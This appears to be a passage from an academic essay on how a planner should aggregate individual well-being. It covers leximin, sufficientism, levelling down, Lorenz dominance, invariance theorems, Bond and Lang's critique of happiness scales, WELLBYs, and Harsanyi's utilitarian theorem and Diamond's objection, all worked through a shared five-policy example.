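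Rank weights also face a version of the calibration problem. With only two people, a mild preference for equality stays mild, because the weights don't change as the stakes grow. But suppose there are 100 people, and each has a weight at most 0.9 times that of the person ranked just below. The worse-off half then has at least 194 times the combined weight of the better-off half. Starting from equality, a loss of one point for each of 50 people outweighs a gain of 190 points for each of the other 50. Nebel and Stefánsson likewise conclude that a widely held family of egalitarian views avoids the prioritarian's dilemmas but faces other, equally serious ones.

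### Leximin

As the weights become steeper, or as *q* falls towards −∞, a planner comes closer to giving the worst off absolute priority. Leximin is the most complete form of this view. It compares the worst-off person under each of two policies. If they are equally well off, it compares the second-worst-off, and so on until there is a difference. In the shared example, it ranks D first, followed by E, A, C and B.

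Unlike the minimum, leximin satisfies the strong Pareto condition. If the person at 5 in policy A rises to 6, the change is an improvement under leximin, because the four lowest levels stay the same and the fifth is higher. Adler and Norheim note that no numerical score can represent leximin, so a planner has to compare policies in pairs.

Leximin also gives no weight to the size of the gains that a planner gives up. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a group of people with the same serious illness, one of whom also has occasional headaches. A drug could either cure everyone else or stop that one person's headaches from getting slightly worse. Leximin requires preventing the worse headaches, even if the drug could cure thousands. It also ranks D above a society with one person at 3.99 and ten people at 10. Raising that one person's happiness by just 0.02, to 4.01, would reverse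 the ranking.

### Enough for everyone

A planner can also fix a level of well-being that counts as enough and maximise the number of people who reach it. A planner who maximises a quantile instead fixes the share of people and raises the level they reach. The table shows how many of the eleven people reach each of three possible thresholds.

| Threshold | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
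| 4 or above | 7 | 6 | 5 | **11** | 0 |
| 5 or above | **7** | 6 | 3 | 6 | 0 |
| 7 or above | 5 | **6** | 3 | 0 | 0 |

Moving the threshold from 4 to 5 changes the choice from D to A, and moving it to 7 changes the choice to B. Counting also ignores how far below the threshold people are. With the threshold at 4, a planner would let the person at 2 in policy A fall to 0 to raise someone from 3 to 4. The count also wouldn't change if everyone in E rose from 3 to 3.9, so the rule fails even the weak Pareto condition.

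Adding up how far each person falls below the threshold works better. With a threshold of 4, the total shortfall is 5 points in A, 18 in B, 12 in C, 0 in D and 11 in E. D has the smallest shortfall for any threshold between 3 and 6.2, and A has the smallest for any higher threshold up to 10. B never has the smallest, because its five worst-off people are so far below the threshold.

Sufficientism is the view that what matters is having enough. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, based on Roger Crisp's work, people below a threshold take absolute priority over people above it. Among those below, gains matter more the worse off someone is. Above the threshold, only the total counts.

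Sufficientism is most persuasive when everyone involved is very well off. If one person is rich and another is even richer, it hardly seems to matter which of them gets an extra benefit. A prioritarian has to say it does, because *g* keeps getting flatter however high well-being goes. Crisp appeals to compassion, which we feel for people in need but not for the rich, and he places the threshold where compassion ends. Sufficientism can therefore explain why hunger is urgent without treating every gap between comfortable people as a smaller case of the same problem.

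Nils Holtug replies with an example about length of life. Suppose that 100 happy years are enough, and that half the population lives for 100 years and the other half for 300. A sufficientist sees no reason to prefer that everyone live for 200 years. Yet if a drug could extend life, many people would want to share it equally. If they are right, the distribution matters even when everyone has enough.

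Absolute priority for people below the threshold also means that a tiny loss to someone just below it outweighs any gain to any number of people just above it, as with leximin. A sufficientist can avoid this problem by summing *g*(*w*), where *g* gets flatter up to the threshold and then continues as a straight line. This keeps the indifference between the rich and the richer but gives up the claim that people below the threshold always come first.

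### Equality and levelling down

A planner whose only aim is to reduce spread chooses E, although D is better for everyone. Parfit called this kind of problem the Levelling Down Objection. If inequality is bad in itself, a disaster that brings the better off down to everyone else's level must be in one way an improvement, even if nobody gains.

Most egalitarians reply that they are pluralists, who also want people to be better off and weigh that against equality. The Gini-weighted score can express this view, because it equals the mean minus a penalty for inequality. D has a mean of 4.82 and a penalty of 0.45, while E has a mean of 3 and no penalty, so D scores higher, by 4.37 to 3.

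A planner who penalises the standard deviation too heavily could prevent a gain that harms nobody. Suppose the score is the mean minus twice the standard deviation. If two people are at 5 and one of them rises to 6, the mean goes up from 5 to 5.5, but the standard deviation goes up from 0 to 0.5, so the score falls from 5 to 4.5. With the Gini weights, such a gain always raises the score, because everyone's weight is positive.

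Parfit's objection also applies to pluralists who always choose D over E, because they still have to say that E is better in one respect. Temkin accepts this and rejects the assumption behind the objection, that nothing can be better in any respect unless it is better for someone. He imagines a woman who can conceive now and have a child whose life is barely worth living, or wait and have a different child with a happy life. Waiting seems better, but it isn't better for the first child, who would then never exist, and conceiving now wouldn't be worse for the second child, who would never exist in that case.

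Prioritarians can respond that the objection has force even without that assumption. If four people have happiness levels of 1, 1, 5 and 5 instead of 3, 7, 10 and 15, all of them are worse off, and it is hard to see anything good about the smaller gaps.

An egalitarian and a prioritarian may rank every policy alike and disagree only about why, because any prioritarian score can be rewritten as total happiness minus some measure of inequality. Levelling down is a decisive objection to making equality the sole aim, since a planner with that aim would choose E. If a pluralist ranks D above E, the objection shows at most that the pluralist has given the wrong reason for a sound choice.

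### Adding up from the worst off

A planner can rule out several policies without choosing a set of weights. Using a method the economist Anthony Shorrocks set out in 1983, the planner adds up well-being starting with the worst-off person. The first column below gives that person's level, the second gives the total for the two worst-off people, and so on up to the total for all eleven.

| Policy | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
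|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 5 | 8 | 11 | 16 | 22 | 30 | 39 | 48 | 58 | 68 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 10 | 18 | 27 | 36 | 46 | 56 |
| C | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 9 | 12 | 16 | 20 | 29 | 38 | 47 |
| D | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 | 20 | 25 | 30 | 35 | 41 | 47 | 53 |
| E | 3 | 6 | 9 | 12 | 15 | 18 | 21 | 24 | 27 | 30 | 33 |

One policy has generalised Lorenz dominance over another if its figure is higher in at least one column and lower in none. A dominates B and C, and D dominates C and E.

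Whenever one policy dominates another, a planner can turn the dominated distribution into the better one using only gains and equalising transfers. To turn B into A, for example, the planner moves two points from the sixth person, who is at 8, to someone at 0, which leaves them at 6 and 2. The planner then raises the other four people at the bottom from 0, 0, 1 and 1 to 3, 3, 3 and 5, without taking points from anyone. To turn C into D, the planner takes three points from each of the three people at 9, shares them among the other eight, and adds six more points.

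Anyone who thinks that gains are good, that equalising transfers do no harm, and that it doesn't matter who has which level must therefore prefer A to B and D to both C and E, which leaves only A and D. A planner who still chooses B for its high median must regard the two-point transfer as harmful, because it lowers the median from 8 to 6. So must a planner who counts the people at 7 or above.

The test doesn't rank A against D. D has the higher figure in the first six columns, the two tie at 30 in the seventh, and A is higher from the eighth onwards. Moving from D to A takes a total of five points from the four lowest ranks and adds a total of 20 to the other seven. A ranks above D under the ordinary mean, the geometric mean and the Gini weights, but below it under the harmonic mean, the cubed weights and leximin. Weighing the 20 points gained against the five lost assumes that a point means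 the same amount of happiness for everyone, wherever it falls on the scale.

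## How well happiness can be measured, and which rules that allows

If a scale doesn't show how one person's points compare with another's, a rule that adds up points can give different answers depending on how each person's scale is numbered.

If the numbers only rank levels of happiness, a planner may replace every level *u* with −1/*u*, because this keeps everyone in the same order (2 becomes −0.5, 4 becomes −0.25 and 10 becomes −0.1). A has a higher mean than D before the change (6.18 against 4.82) but a lower one after it (−0.219 against −0.214). A has the higher median both times.

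Adding up −1/*u* ranks policies in the same way as the harmonic mean, which gives strong priority to the worse off. On an ordinal scale, a planner who maximises the mean therefore differs from one who maximises the harmonic mean only in the numbers used to label levels of happiness.

Invariance requires that a rule rank policies the same way after the scale is relabelled, as long as the relabelling preserves all the information the scale carries. Amartya Sen brought the idea into social choice theory in 1970. *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach* (Roberts, 2006) reviews the theorems that followed, which show how few rules are invariant on each kind of scale. These theorems also assume that the rule gives a consistent ranking whatever people's levels are, that its ranking of two options depends only on people's levels under those two, that it ranks one option above another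 if everyone is better off under it (weak Pareto), and that it ignores who has which level (anonymity).

| What a planner can compare | Relabellings that preserve this information | Rules that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Each person's own order of options | A different increasing function for each person | None |
| Levels between people | The same increasing function for everyone | The level at one rank, such as the minimum or the median |
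| Gains between people, but not levels | Multiplying all levels by one positive number, then adding a different constant for each person | The total |
| Levels and gains | Multiplying all levels by one positive number, then adding the same constant for everyone | The total, the level at one rank, Gini weights and others |
| Levels, gains and ratios | Multiplying all levels by one positive number | All of the above, power means and others |

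A rule that is invariant on one scale is also invariant on any scale that carries more information. A planner who can compare levels of happiness may use the median, and may still use it after learning to compare gains and ratios. Better measurement allows the mean too, so the planner can't choose between the two on the basis of measurement alone.

### Knowing only each person's own order

In 1932 the economist Lionel Robbins asserted that nobody can compare one person's happiness with another's. Economists who accepted this could no longer say whether it was better for two people to have $50,000 each or for one to have $20,000 and the other $80,000. Kenneth Arrow's 1951 impossibility theorem shows how little a planner can do without such comparisons.

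If the planner must treat people alike (anonymity), two people are enough to show the problem. Suppose Ann ranks the options Z, Y, X from best to worst, and Ben ranks them X, Z, Y. Ann prefers Y to X and Ben prefers X to Y. The planner cannot tell whose preference is stronger, so X and Y must tie. X and Z must tie for the same reason. But Ann and Ben both prefer Z to Y, so Z must rank above Y, and X cannot tie with both. The argument assumes that the names of the options make no difference. *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice* (d'Aspremont and Gevers, 1977) derives this assumption from the strong Pareto condition and the requirement that only people's happiness levels under the two options being compared matter.

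Sen showed in 1970 that knowing the relative size of each person's own gains doesn't help a planner who can't compare gains between people. When the planner ranks X against Y, only people's happiness levels under X and Y may count. Each person then has a single gap between two levels, and the planner can't tell whether that gap is large or small without a third level or another person's gap to compare it with.

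### Comparing levels

If the same relabelling has to apply to everyone, the planner can tell who is worse off than whom. Louis Gevers in 1979 and Kevin Roberts in 1980 showed that society's ranking must then follow the level of whoever holds one particular rank. That rank may be the lowest, the highest or any in between, so the median is allowed. The result is closely related to Chambers's characterisation of quantiles, in which stretching the scale forces a rule to return a level that somebody has.

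*Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government?* (Berdoz and Wattenhofer, 2024) uses these theorems to choose an objective for an AI system that makes policy. For comparable levels, it lists only the minimum and the maximum, the two extremes of the power-mean family. The list should also include the median, which is ruled out only if a planner imposes further conditions.

Separability is one such condition. d'Aspremont and Gevers combine it with the strong Pareto condition and consider a planner who can compare only levels of happiness. They prove that when two people's interests conflict and one is worse off than the other under both options, the planner must either always side with the worse-off person or always side with the better-off one.

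An example shows why there is no middle position. Suppose one option puts two people at 2 and 9, and another puts them at 7 and 8. A planner could reasonably choose the second option, because the worse-off person would gain five points while the other lost one. Now suppose the second option puts them at 2.01 and 2.02 instead, so the worse-off person would gain 0.01 and the other would lose 6.98. The four levels still come in the same order, so an increasing function can turn 7 into 2.01 and 8 into 2.02 while leaving 2 and 9 unchanged. A planner who chose the second option in the first case must therefore choose it again.

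D'Aspremont and Gevers add a "minimal equity" condition to rule out always siding with the better off. The condition excludes only leximax, which mirrors leximin by starting from the best-off person and working down. Leximin is then the only rule left. Its absolute priority for the worst off therefore comes mostly from using a scale that cannot show how much anyone gains or loses, not from a strong premise about fairness. A planner who can measure gains need not accept that priority.

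### Comparing gains

Suppose instead that a planner can compare gains between people but not levels. d'Aspremont and Gevers prove that, under the strong Pareto condition and anonymity, the planner must then rank options by total happiness. Their proof, adapted from the mathematician John Milnor, is short for two people. Suppose one option puts Ann at 2 and Ben at 9, and another puts Ann at 6 and Ben at 5, so that both total 11.

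1. Since levels are not comparable between people, the planner may move each person's zero separately. Subtracting 2 from Ann's levels and 5 from Ben's leaves Ann at 0 and Ben at 4 under one option, and Ann at 4 and Ben at 0 under the other.
2. These options differ only in who has which level, so by anonymity they tie.
3. By invariance, the original options tie too.
4. If Ben were at 10 instead of 9 in the original first option, the strong Pareto condition would make that option better than before. It would therefore also be better than the second option, which now has the lower total.

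For larger groups, the proof sorts the levels, subtracts the smaller level at each rank, and repeats this until nothing is left. Without anonymity, the rule can be a weighted sum in which some people count for more than others.

The argument depends mainly on subtracting different amounts from Ann and Ben. A planner who can compare levels will object that this hides how badly off Ann is at 2, which is lower than anyone in the second option. d'Aspremont and Gevers acknowledge that utilitarians' lack of concern for the distribution of happiness is built into this invariance condition. The theorem therefore supports using the total if a planner knows only how much people gain, but not if the planner also knows how well off they are and thinks both matter.

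Adding up happiness also requires more than knowing which gains and losses are larger. Suppose a policy helps Ann and hurts Ben and Cat, and that Ann's gain is larger than Ben's loss, which is larger than Cat's. The total falls by two if the changes are +5, −4 and −3, but rises by one if they are +8, −4 and −3, although the order of the sizes is the same. Roberts proves that if a planner has only this order for the two options under comparison, the only workable rule gives equal weight to two people and none to anybody else.

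Information about other options can let the planner compare Ann's gain with Ben's and Cat's combined losses. Suppose a third option would raise Ben above his present level by exactly as much as Cat would lose under the policy. The difference in Ben's happiness between the policy and the third option then equals the two losses combined, and the planner can compare it with Ann's gain. Maximising the total thus relies on facts about options nobody is considering, which Roberts says is not widely understood.

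### Comparing levels, gains and ratios

d'Aspremont and Gevers think that once we allow any comparisons between people, it is natural to allow comparisons of both levels and gains. The Gini-weighted average is then available, since multiplying all levels by one number and adding another changes every policy's score in the same way. Separability would exclude it. Roberts reports that Robert Deschamps and Gevers showed in 1978 that a planner who imposes separability on this scale must focus on the worst off, the best off or the total.

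Even without separability, this scale limits the views a planner can hold about inequality. In Roberts's example, a planner is indifferent between two people at 10 and two people at 8 and 14. The planner must also be indifferent between two people at 10 and two people at 9 and 12, or at 6 and 18, because these pairs halve and double the distances from 10. All four pairs score 10 if the worse-off person gets a weight of two-thirds and the better-off person one-third. A planner who tolerates small inequalities but finds large ones disproportionately bad cannot express that view on this scale.

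The geometric mean can express the view that a gain that offsets a loss may no longer do so when both are doubled. Two people at 10 tie with one at 8 and one at 12.5, since both pairs multiply to 100. Doubling the distances from 10 gives 6 and 15, which multiply to 90 and rank lower. But the geometric mean, like the harmonic mean, needs a happiness scale with a meaningful zero.

A ratio scale has a meaningful zero and comparable ratios. Nebel (2024) regards a ratio scale shared across people as the strongest kind on which anyone could plausibly measure welfare. Such a scale is demanding because, as Roberts points out, people readily understand the claim that one person is better off than another, but not the claim that one is three times as well off.

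*Fairness Behind a Veil of Ignorance* (Heidari, Gummadi and colleagues, 2018) sets out the conditions that lead from a ratio scale to power means. Anonymity, continuity, separability and a Pareto condition imply that distributions of happiness are ranked by a sum of the form *g*(*w*₁) + … + *g*(*w*ₙ). If multiplying everyone's level by the same number must also leave the ranking unchanged, *g* has to be a power or a logarithm. For example, if a small gain to someone at 2 counts four times as much as the same gain to someone at 8, then a small gain to someone at 4 must count four times as much as the same gain to someone at 16. The relative weight of two people's gains can therefore depend only on the ratio of their levels, and the only continuous weights with this property are those of the form 1/*w*^γ.

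None of these conditions fixes γ. A planner who also thinks equalising transfers are improvements must make γ positive, but could still choose a value that favours either A or D. The conditions beyond invariance are also moral claims that a planner may reject; for example, someone who prefers rank weights rejects separability. d'Aspremont and Gevers say in their 2002 survey, *Social welfare functionals and interpersonal comparability*, that the approach helps people see which value judgements are compatible, but cannot give them a "complete ready-made recipe".

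### Rough comparisons

A comparison of happiness may be impossible because it has no meaning, or only because nobody has the information needed to make it. Roberts stresses that the theorems have most force in the first case. If gains in happiness are comparable in principle, a planner can estimate them, and a rough estimate may be enough.

Sen's example is the burning of Rome. We can accept that the emperor Nero gained less happiness from the fire than all the other Romans together lost, even if nobody can measure either amount. Sen proposed considering every way of comparing people's gains that fits the evidence, and ranking one option above another only if it has the higher total happiness under all of them.

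This method can sometimes rank A and D. Suppose each person holds the same rank under both policies, and a point may represent more happiness for some people than for others. Since moving from D to A takes five points from the losers and gives the gainers 20, total happiness is higher under A as long as a point represents less than four times as much happiness for any loser as for any gainer. If the evidence allows larger differences, A and D may remain unranked. A planner who cannot show that people's scales are exactly equal may still be confident that they differ by less than a factor of four.

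Another approach estimates happiness from income. A researcher asks what income, in standard circumstances, would leave people as well off as they are now. If someone in poor health with $60,000 would be equally well off in good health with $40,000, their score is 40. Roberts notes that with these scores a planner can use any rule, including those a ratio scale excludes. But the method assumes that people with the same score are equally happy. A cheerful person and a gloomy one could both score 40 while differing greatly in how well their lives go.

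### Relabelling survey answers

Surveys usually ask people to choose among a few ordered answers. The General Social Survey in the United States, for instance, asks whether they are "very happy", "pretty happy" or "not too happy". Researchers who compare average happiness have to decide how far apart these answers are. *The sad truth about happiness scales* (Bond and Lang, 2019) argues that the answers do not contain this information, and that different plausible spacings can reverse well-known findings.

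With three possible answers, one group has the higher mean under every relabelling only if nobody in that group gives the lowest answer, nobody in the other group gives the highest, and the first group's share of highest answers is at least as large as the other group's share of middle answers. The test is strict because people who give the same answer may differ in how happy they are. In an empirical appendix with the same title, Bond and Lang (2018) find no pair of groups that passes a test of this kind. In a survey of 59 countries, Malaysia was the only one where nobody chose the lowest answer.

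Researchers tend to assume that happiness within each group follows a bell curve. If two curves have the same spread, the group with the higher mean is happier at every rank, and relabelling the scale can't change that as long as it keeps the order. If the spreads differ, the more unequal group has happier people at the top and unhappier people at the bottom. Stretching the top of the scale then raises that group's mean relative to the other's, and stretching the bottom lowers it.

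Suppose happiness is normally distributed in North, with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, and in South, with a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 1.5. If a researcher replaces each level *h* with exp(*h*), both distributions become lognormal. South then has the higher mean, 6.86 against 4.48, but North keeps the higher median, 2.72 against 2.23.

Bond and Lang apply this relabelling at different strengths to nine findings. They use exp(*ch*) to stretch the top of the scale and −exp(−*ch*) to stretch the bottom, where a larger *c* means more stretching. The last column of the table shows, for each *c*, how large each step up the scale becomes relative to the step just below it. Before stretching, every step on the bell-curve scale is as wide as the range covered by "pretty happy" in the American survey, or by the second-lowest answer in the others.

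| Finding | On the bell-curve scale | After relabelling | Size of each step compared with the one below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of one point of unemployment in 14 European countries | 1.73 points of inflation | 1 point of inflation | 1.5 times |
| National income and mean happiness in the United States | Happiness falls as income rises | Happiness rises very slightly with income | 0.5 times |
| Life satisfaction by age among men in Denmark | Roughly U-shaped | Rises with age, or falls with age | 3.8 times, or 0.26 times |
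| Nigeria's rank among 59 countries | 5th | 1st, or 59th | 5.6 times, or 0.18 times |

In the European case, the assumed distribution of happiness can change a conclusion that matters for policy. Rafael Di Tella, Robert MacCulloch and Andrew Oswald estimated in 2001 that a percentage point of unemployment reduces national happiness about 1.7 times as much as a point of inflation. Bond and Lang get almost the same ratio for 1983 to 2002 if they assume happiness follows a bell curve. If they stretch the top of the distribution enough to make happiness as unequal as American incomes, higher unemployment goes with higher mean happiness, though the estimate is too imprecise to rule out no effect. If they stretch the bottom similarly, unemployment reduces mean happiness 2.1 times as much as inflation.

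These results make sense if unemployment mainly hurts people who are already unhappy. Stretching the bottom of the scale gives their losses more weight, as a prioritarian would want, and the Kolm–Pollak rule adds up the same formula, −exp(−*ch*). Survey answers therefore can't settle Broome's question of whether a planner who weights unemployment heavily is a prioritarian or a utilitarian using a different scale.

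### How much relabelling is plausible

A researcher who relies on mean happiness can reply that a relabelling should fit what people know about happiness as well as keep everyone in order. Nigeria comes first only if each step up the scale counts 5.6 times as much as the one below, so the same-sized stretch of the scale counts about 174 times as much three steps higher. It is hard to believe that a rise among the very happy matters so much more than an equal-looking rise among the unhappy.

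This reply works well against the extreme country rankings but poorly against the result on unemployment. Steps that grow by a factor of 1.5 are not obviously wrong, and they are enough to change the ratio from 1.73 to 1. The American result falls between these cases. If each step is half the size of the one below, the relation between income and happiness becomes slightly positive, but it is statistically significant at the usual 5% level only when each step is about a tenth of the one below.

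Bond and Lang compare the happiness distributions their relabellings produce with the distributions of American income and wealth, and argue that a happiness distribution of similar shape would be no less valid than a bell curve. They offer the comparison as a reference point. It is weak evidence about how happiness is distributed, because if each extra dollar brings less happiness than the last, happiness should be less skewed towards the top than income.

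Some patterns also hold when the scale is stretched. In Spain, France, Ireland and Portugal, life satisfaction changes with age in much the same way whether Bond and Lang stretch the top of the scale, stretch the bottom or keep the bell curve. Their results are therefore a reason to check how much relabelling each finding can withstand, rather than dismiss every comparison of means.

### Medians and the meaning of "very happy"

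Comparing medians avoids the problem of unequal steps, and on a bell curve the median equals the mean. Under all of Bond and Lang's relabellings, ranking the 59 countries by median would therefore give the same order as ranking them by their bell-curve means, with Nigeria always fifth.

That stability makes the median less informative. When there are only four possible answers, the median person in two countries may well give the same one, and a researcher has to report a tie or make assumptions about how people are spread within each answer. The median also ignores losses among people already in the less happy half, so a planner who used it to weigh unemployment against inflation could give no weight to the misery of the unemployed.

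Both measures also assume that people mean the same thing by the same answer. A survey with three answers cannot show whether men are happier than women or have a lower standard for calling themselves happy. With four answers, Bond and Lang can test whether different groups share the same boundary for the top answer, provided that happiness can be relabelled to fit a bell curve. They reject the combination of a shared boundary and a bell curve in every case they test, which may mean that groups use the answers differently or that the bell curve is the wrong shape. If groups do use the answers differently, a country where people say "very happy" more readily can have a misleadingly high median as well as mean.

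### Happiness in official appraisal

Governments and international reports still mainly use means and totals. The World Happiness Report has long ranked countries by the mean rating people give their lives on a ladder from 0 to 10. British Treasury guidance from 2021 lets officials value policies in WELLBYs, or well-being-adjusted life years. One WELLBY is a one-point change in one person's life satisfaction, on a scale from 0 to 10, for one year.

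*Wellbeing as the Goal for Society*, a textbook chapter from Cambridge University Press, sets out the theory behind this approach. It starts with the sum of everyone's well-being over time and discounts future years slightly (the official British rate for this purpose is 1.5% a year). When a policy changes the number of births, the chapter counts WELLBYs per person born, which makes the measure a mean rather than a total.

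Adding up WELLBYs requires equal steps on the scale, and counting extra years of life also requires a meaningful zero. The chapter acknowledges that treating someone at 8 as twice as happy as someone at 4 is a further assumption. This assumption can determine which policy ranks higher. Suppose a treatment gives one person ten more years at 7, while another programme raises 60 people by one point for a year. Without discounting, the treatment is worth 70 WELLBYs and the programme 60. But if being dead is equivalent to a life at 2 rather than 0, each extra year is worth five points and the treatment only 50 WELLBYs.

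The chapter argues that choosing how to combine people's well-being "is not a scientific matter". It advises planners to compare totals first, then see how much the result changes when gains to less happy people count for more. Giving those gains more weight has the same effect as stretching the bottom of the scale, so this step also checks the result against one of Bond and Lang's two kinds of relabelling. To check it against the other, a planner would have to stretch the top as well.

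In the shared example, A ranks above D under every power mean except those that give strong priority to the worse off. A planner who doubts that the steps on the survey scale are equal can therefore still choose A, unless those doubts are large. To narrow the range further, the planner needs evidence beyond the survey answers, such as the choices between gambles that Harsanyi used to obtain a cardinal scale.

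## Harsanyi's derivation of the sum

The economist John Harsanyi used choices between gambles both to measure people's happiness and to argue that society should add it up. Utilitarians had long lacked an argument for adding happiness up. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, note that John Stuart Mill, Henry Sidgwick and Richard Hare all defended utilitarianism but took the adding up for granted. By the 1950s many economists had abandoned the sum. Abram Bergson had recommended replacing it with a function of any form, which each person could choose according to their own values. In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955), Harsanyi argued that a few conditions on choices under risk rule out every function except a weighted sum.

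### Measuring utility with gambles

A lottery is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each. Suppose Ann's best outcome has a utility of 10 and her worst a utility of 0. To place a third outcome on this scale, we find the lottery between the best and the worst that is exactly as good for her as getting the third outcome for certain. If that lottery gives her a 70% chance of the best outcome, the third outcome has a utility of 7.

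A lottery's expected utility is the sum of its outcomes' utilities, each multiplied by its probability. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s that ranking lotteries by expected utility follows from a few conditions. The most important, independence, requires that if one lottery is better for Ann than another, it is still better when a coin toss decides whether she faces that choice or gets some third lottery instead. The zero and unit of Ann's utility scale are arbitrary, but the relative sizes of the gaps between outcomes are not, so the scale is cardinal.

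Harsanyi took these rankings to be people's preferences. In *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, Greaves treats them as rankings of how good each lottery is for the person. The two readings coincide if a person's good consists in getting what they prefer.

### The 1955 theorem

The theorem has three premises:

1. Each person's ranking of lotteries follows expected utility.
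2. Society's ranking of lotteries follows expected utility too.
3. If two lotteries are equally good for everyone, they are equally good for society. If one is better for somebody and worse for nobody, it is better for society.

The third premise is the Pareto condition, applied ex ante, meaning to each person's prospects before chance has resolved, rather than ex post, to the outcomes afterwards. These premises imply that society must rank lotteries by a weighted sum of individual utilities, with a positive weight for each person.

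The proof for two people needs little more than coin tosses. *V*(*a*, *b*) is the value to society of an outcome that gives Ann a utility of *a* and Ben a utility of *b*, with *V*(0, 0) set at 0.

1. One coin toss leads to (*a*, *b*) on heads and (0, 0) on tails. Another leads to (*a*, 0) on heads and (0, *b*) on tails. Both give Ann an expected utility of *a*/2 and Ben one of *b*/2, so the two tosses are equally good for each of them.
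2. By the third premise, the tosses are equally good for society. By the second, society values each toss at the average of its two outcomes. Therefore *V*(*a*, *b*) = *V*(*a*, 0) + *V*(0, *b*).
3. For Ann, the outcome (7, 0) is exactly as good as a 70% chance of (10, 0) and a 30% chance of (0, 0). Ben is at 0 either way, so *V*(7, 0) is 70% of *V*(10, 0). The same reasoning applies at every level, so the value to society rises in proportion to Ann's utility, and likewise to Ben's.
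4. Society's value is therefore α*a* + β*b*, where α and β are fixed numbers. Both are positive, because a gain to one person that costs the other nothing makes society better off.

This version assumes that outcomes such as (*a*, 0) and (0, *b*) are possible. *Measure of Morality* (2025) explicitly assumes a state of society for every combination of utilities. Greaves states the theorem for a finite list of outcomes without this assumption, though the proof is then more abstract.

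### Where equal weights come from

So far the weights mean very little, because Ann's scale and Ben's are separate. A planner can double all of Ann's utilities and halve her weight α without changing any ranking. They can also rescale both people's utilities until each weight is 1, but this doesn't show that the two people count equally. Greaves accepts that the theorem establishes at most a weighted form of utilitarianism. *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* likewise points out that equal weights require giving the utility scales a cardinal meaning that the theorem doesn't supply.

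Two more assumptions make the weights equal. The planner needs a common unit, so that a point is the same gain for Ann as for Ben, and anonymity, so that (10, 0) and (0, 10) are equally good. Then 10α equals 10β, so α equals β. McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2020), in *Utilitarianism with and without expected utility*, distinguish Harsanyi's "social aggregation theorem", which gives a weighted sum, from his "utilitarian theorem", which assumes comparisons between people and gives an unweighted sum. If the scores in the shared example are utilities that can be compared between people, the planner has to choose A.

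### Diamond's coin

*Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026) divides the long debate over the theorem into questions about its ethical meaning and questions about distributional equity. In 1967, Peter Diamond raised the best-known question about equity. A planner can either give an indivisible benefit to Ann or toss a fair coin to decide whether Ann or Ben gets it. Both would gain equally from it. Diamond thought the toss was better because it gives Ben a chance.

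The table adds a third option, in which the coin toss determines whether both people benefit or neither does. Ann's utility comes first in each pair.

| Option | Heads | Tails | Ann's expected utility | Ben's expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann gets the benefit either way | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1 | 0 |
| The coin decides who gets it | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| The coin decides whether both benefit or neither | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

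The expected total is 1 in every row, so a planner who follows Harsanyi is indifferent among all three options. Someone who cares about equality ex ante prefers the second to the first because it equalises people's chances. Someone who cares about equality ex post prefers the third to the second because Ann and Ben end up equal however the coin lands.

These two preferences conflict with different premises. Ranking the third option above the second violates the Pareto condition, since each person has the same prospects under both. Ranking the second above the first violates the requirement that society follow expected utility, which implies that if (1, 0) and (0, 1) are equally good, a toss between them is exactly as good as either. Diamond's objection therefore applies to the sum and also to a planner who scores each outcome by its minimum and averages the scores, since (1, 0) and (0, 1)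 have the same minimum.

A defender of expected utility can ask what Diamond's planner should do after the coin has landed in Ann's favour. The planner can now give her the benefit or toss again, which looks like the original choice. If tossing was better than giving her the benefit outright, it should still be better now, and nobody would ever get the benefit. Diamond could answer that Ben has already had his chance. But then (1, 0) after a fair toss is a better outcome than (1, 0) without one, and the planner can include the toss in the description of the outcome.

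John Broome defends Harsanyi by arguing that if Ben is treated unfairly when he gets no chance, the unfairness harms him, so his utility in the first row should be below 0. The first option then has the lower total, and all three premises still hold. But this defence makes the theorem harder to apply. The theorem assumes that outcomes can appear in any lottery, yet a planner can hardly choose "Ann gets the benefit after a fair toss" as a certain outcome. The planner also needs a separate theory of fairness to determine how much harm Ben suffers.

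### When everyone's prospects improve

In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a planner can leave Carlie and Dave at a well-being of 46 each for certain, or choose a gamble that gives one of them 80 and the other 20, with equal chances of either arrangement. The gamble gives each an expected well-being of 50, so if expected well-being measures how good a prospect is for them, both are better off with the gamble. But a planner who adds up the square roots of their well-being prefers 46 each to either outcome of the gamble.

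A prioritarian therefore has to decide whether to apply the square root to outcomes or to prospects. The ex post version adds up the square roots of people's well-being in each outcome and then takes the expected value of those sums. The ex ante version calculates each person's expected well-being and then adds up the square roots of those expected values. Marc Fleurbaey proposed a third version, which Pettigrew describes as a slight variant on standard prioritarianism in *On justifying an account of moral goodness to each individual* (2024). It scores each outcome by the level of well-being that would be just as good as that outcome if everyone had it, and then takes the expected value of those scores.

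The next table also includes a gamble that leaves Carlie and Dave either both at 80 or both at 20. Each figure is the level that, if both people had it for certain, the planner would regard as just as good as the gamble. The planner takes the gamble if the figure is above 46.

| Rule | One at 80, the other at 20 | Both at 80 or both at 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected total | 50 | 50 |
| Ex post prioritarian | 45 | 45 |
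| Ex ante prioritarian | 50 | 50 |
| Fleurbaey's version | 45 | 50 |

The ex post planner refuses both gambles, although each would improve everyone's prospects. The second refusal is especially hard to defend, since that gamble can't create inequality. Fleurbaey's version accepts the second gamble but still refuses the first, overriding both people. The ex ante planner respects their prospects and shares Diamond's preference for the coin. However, this planner accepts the first gamble knowing that every possible result is worse, by the planner's own standard, than 46 each.

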